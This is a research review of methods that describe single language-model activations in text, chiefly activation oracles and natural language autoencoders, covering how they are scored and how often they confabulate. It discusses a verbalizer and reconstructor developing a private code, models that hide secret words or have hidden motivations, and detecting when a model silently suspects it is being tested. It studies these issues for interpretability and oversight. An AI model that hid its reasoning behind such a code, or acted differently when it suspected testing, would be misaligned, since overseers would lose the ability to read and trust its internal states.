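Researchers can test a neuron, feature or attention head on as many inputs as they like. A newer task is to describe the single activation vector that one layer produces at one token of one text. For example, a developer might want to know what a model represented just before it refused a request. Nobody has a correct description of such a vector to use as a reference, so scores rely on some kind of prediction. Optimizing a predictive score may then make the text worse, which is the opposite of the earlier worry.

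### Questions with known answers

One approach is to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task that *LatentQA* introduced. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of examples and called them activation oracles. The prompt has a placeholder for each activation, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software rescales the activation v to the length of the oracle's own vector h and adds the two:

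h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a conversation's standing instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the activations.

The main tests used models with known secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. From activations on prompts that did not mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, while the best earlier method for reading a model's internals did so 4% of the time. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

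These scores need no reference description because the experimenters know the answer. The scores can't show how reliable an oracle is on an ordinary model, where nobody knows the answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles of their own and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does without questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor receives only that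 text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, rescaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely if it led to a small error.

Papers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

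FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.60 and the reconstructions give 0.18, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstruction score is a behavior-predicting score with the reconstructor as the simulator. The simulators in earlier sections played no part in producing the explanations they scored, but the reconstructor is trained together with the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code. The objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

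To prevent this, the team first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of these summaries. FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

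The explanations became more informative, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Writing quality declined steadily. The explanations also made many false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, cites an explanation that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more often right. They recommend reading explanations for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

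### More useful and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and measured usefulness, accuracy and writing separately. The judge was always the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it received different material for each task:

- For usefulness, it read the explanation without the source text and answered questions. It classified the source text in 12 ways, picked the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
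- For accuracy, it compared the explanation with the source text, claim by claim. A claim that the text contradicted or did not support counted as a confabulation.
- For writing, it read only the explanation and counted defects such as unclear wording, inconsistencies and repetition.

An explanation can earn points for usefulness just by conveying the topic. As a stricter test, the team gave the judge either the right explanation or one for a very similar text with a different answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share nearly all their words but give different answers to "Who lent the book?" The score is

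log [p(correct answer | right explanation) / p(correct answer | similar text's explanation)]

The score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. A score of 2.4 means that the right explanation typically made the correct answer about 11 times as probable as the other explanation did. The explanations had therefore gained information about the particular text.

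The descriptions also got worse in other ways. An index combining the share of confabulated claims and the number of writing defects rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. A rising FVE is therefore no sign that accuracy is improving, but these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the decline, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

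In one case, the source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two resemble the real surname. A reconstructor might well get closer to the activation from such names than from no name, which would reward the verbalizer for inventing them.

The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs, the team's reruns of the same method, and Flow-NLA, the team's proposed fix. Anthropic released no NLA for Apertus.

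| Model and method | Classification accuracy | Predicting answer, refusal or clarification (F1) | Confabulated claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerun | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B, rerun | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
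| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, rerun | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The confabulation rates are very high, but most of the confabulation was already there after the warm start. Reconstruction training raised the share of confabulated claims by at most 11 percentage points. Some of the claims counted as confabulated may also be right about the model. If an explanation correctly states that the model is about to write a particular word, the judge may mark the claim as unsupported because the source text can't confirm it. Fraser-Taliente's team counted only claims that a judge could verify against the text, which may explain, along with the different models and judges, why they saw no rise.

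### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the reconstruction score can reward. An explanation usually fits many possible activations, and the reconstructor has to give one answer. For vectors of length 1, the lowest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the explanation fits. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the explanation. The verbalizer gets no reward for this true and informative statement.

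Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

noisy copy = a × activation + b × random noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" rules out north and makes the true direction easier to recover. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the reconstructor does at many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. In the compass example, the explanation now scores about log 2 higher than an uninformative one because it halves the number of possibilities.

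With Flow-NLA, usefulness rose about as much as with ordinary training, while the share of confabulated claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Writing defects rose by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 under ordinary training. So usefulness can rise without a matching loss of accuracy. But at least 60% of claims were still confabulated on every model, and the new reward still favors anything that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true. The compass example shows why the old score gives too little weight to some true statements, but it doesn't fully explain why the new one leads to fewer false ones. The runs also differed in technical ways, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

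### Changing one claim at a time

The score for a whole explanation doesn't show which claims earned it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the released Qwen NLA by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. A claim counted as grounded if the reconstruction score then fell by more than a threshold:

score(explanation) − score(explanation with the claim changed) > τ

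The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. Complete explanations scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a more lenient 0.02. The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the text's general meaning and hardly at all on its details.

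The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An ungrounded claim can also be true, since grounding shows only whether the reconstructor uses the claim. Dingeto thinks most of the details are missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer can only guess them. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activation directly) was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist.

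Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories built from a template, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the two parts developed a private code in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of these coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not just due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

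*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found no such code in a released NLA. Having another model rewrite the explanations moved the reconstructions by only 2.1% of the distance to a different activation's explanation. However, the NLA's reconstructor did not reliably detect false claims. It ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference could be chance.

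As with the image-selection test for captions, an evaluation with unrelated rivals can give a perfect score to explanations whose details are worthless. Denamganaï recommends rivals that match the original in topic and level of detail. One flaw in the experiment is that it treated the verbalizer's own text as the true account, so given the confabulation rates, some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

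### Identifying an activation and explaining it

The tests so far concern claims about the input text. Developers are usually more interested in claims about what the model is doing, which are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't support such claims at all, because a text can identify the right activation and still be wrong about what it does. Their example is an explanation that makes two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list of words alone. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

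Fraser-Taliente's team found some evidence that the score depends on whether claims are true. When they deleted one claim at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, and that true claims matter more because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

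Better evidence for those comes from changing the model's internal state. As Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, its NLA explanation mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation produced a vector that made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

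Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect the output but doubt that the second experiment reveals a belief, because the activation might just represent the instructions in the prompt. Their objection to the word "belief" is fair. But the experiment supports the claim that the activation carries information about which answers earn a reward, which a reconstruction score alone could not have shown.

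The same dispute affects a main use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Activations that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results, so these findings show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

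### A baseline that reads only the text

An accurate description tells a developer nothing new if it only repeats the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model, and LIT is the training method from *LatentQA*. The paper uses both to answer factual questions about a subject named in the input, such as a country's currency. The baseline is the same model, given the input text and the question but no activations.

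| Question | LIT, Llama 3.1 | Text only, Llama 3.1 | LIT, Ministral | Text only, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
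| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On Llama, the baseline did at least as well as LIT on four of the six tasks, and LIT was clearly better only on the two about athletes. On Ministral, the baseline also led on four tasks. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 and 0.27. Like the explanation-free rules for fuzzing, the baseline doesn't prove that the method took a shortcut. LIT never received the input text, so it must have identified the subject from the activations. But it could then have answered using facts stored in its own weights, in which case its answers wouldn't be evidence of what the other model has stored.

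Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training a separate model to recover the input text from activations. An ordinary Llama given the recovered text scored 0.82 on currencies, 0.68 on companies and 0.42 on constellations, about the same as LIT. They also trained a model on facts about invented people that the verbalizer had not been trained on. Both methods then scored 0 on all six kinds of fact. When they trained only the verbalizer on the facts, LIT scored 0.12 to 0.45, although the activations came from a model without that training. Chance may account for some of that, but a faithful description would not have contained the facts.

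Later methods do somewhat better. On a similar set of invented people, activation oracles for open models named about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 named 35%. The prompt contained only the person's name, so the facts had to come from the model's training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference in activations between a model with a secret word and the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Subtracting the original model's activations should remove much of the information about the input, so this is good evidence that an NLA can convey more than the input text.

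An auditing experiment is harder to interpret. Agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have drawn on information about the motivation in its own weights. An auditor who only wants to discover the motivation can still use these descriptions, but they are weaker evidence that a particular activation contained it.

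The text-only baseline also matters for the usefulness scores. Fraser-Taliente's team acknowledges that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all its evaluations, and the same must be true of the 12 classification tasks that Lek's team used. These tests can show that one NLA is more informative than another, but not that either is better than reading the input text.

### Checks for individual claims

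Good reconstruction shows that a text carries information about an activation, but individual claims in the text can still be false. How to check a claim depends on what it is about.

Anyone can check a claim about the input, such as the name of a king in a historical text, against the input itself. Lek's team used a single language model as the judge, so people should check a sample of its verdicts. To find out whether the activation itself contains the name, researchers can replace it in the description with another king of the same dynasty and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. The reconstructor should not have been trained with the verbalizer, because the two could have developed a private code that passes the test. The test also misses many facts that the activation does contain, so a linear probe is a useful second check.

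Šekrst and Geld propose a routine version of the rhyme experiment for claims about the model's reasoning. Researchers edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and they should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model's behavior changes as the claim implies. Testing claims about hidden knowledge requires two controls, a baseline that reads only the input and a verbalizer that lacks the knowledge in question.

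Dingeto goes further and changes the model under study, using a method called RECAP that trains it together with simple classifiers so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, newly trained verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M they did so only 44 to 46% of the time, but an independent probe could usually tell true claims from false ones, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote false explanations to get high reconstruction scores, the probe's AUC was still 0.95 with RECAP but fell to chance without it. However, developers must choose the facts before training, so RECAP can't check unexpected findings, which are the main reason to use an NLA.
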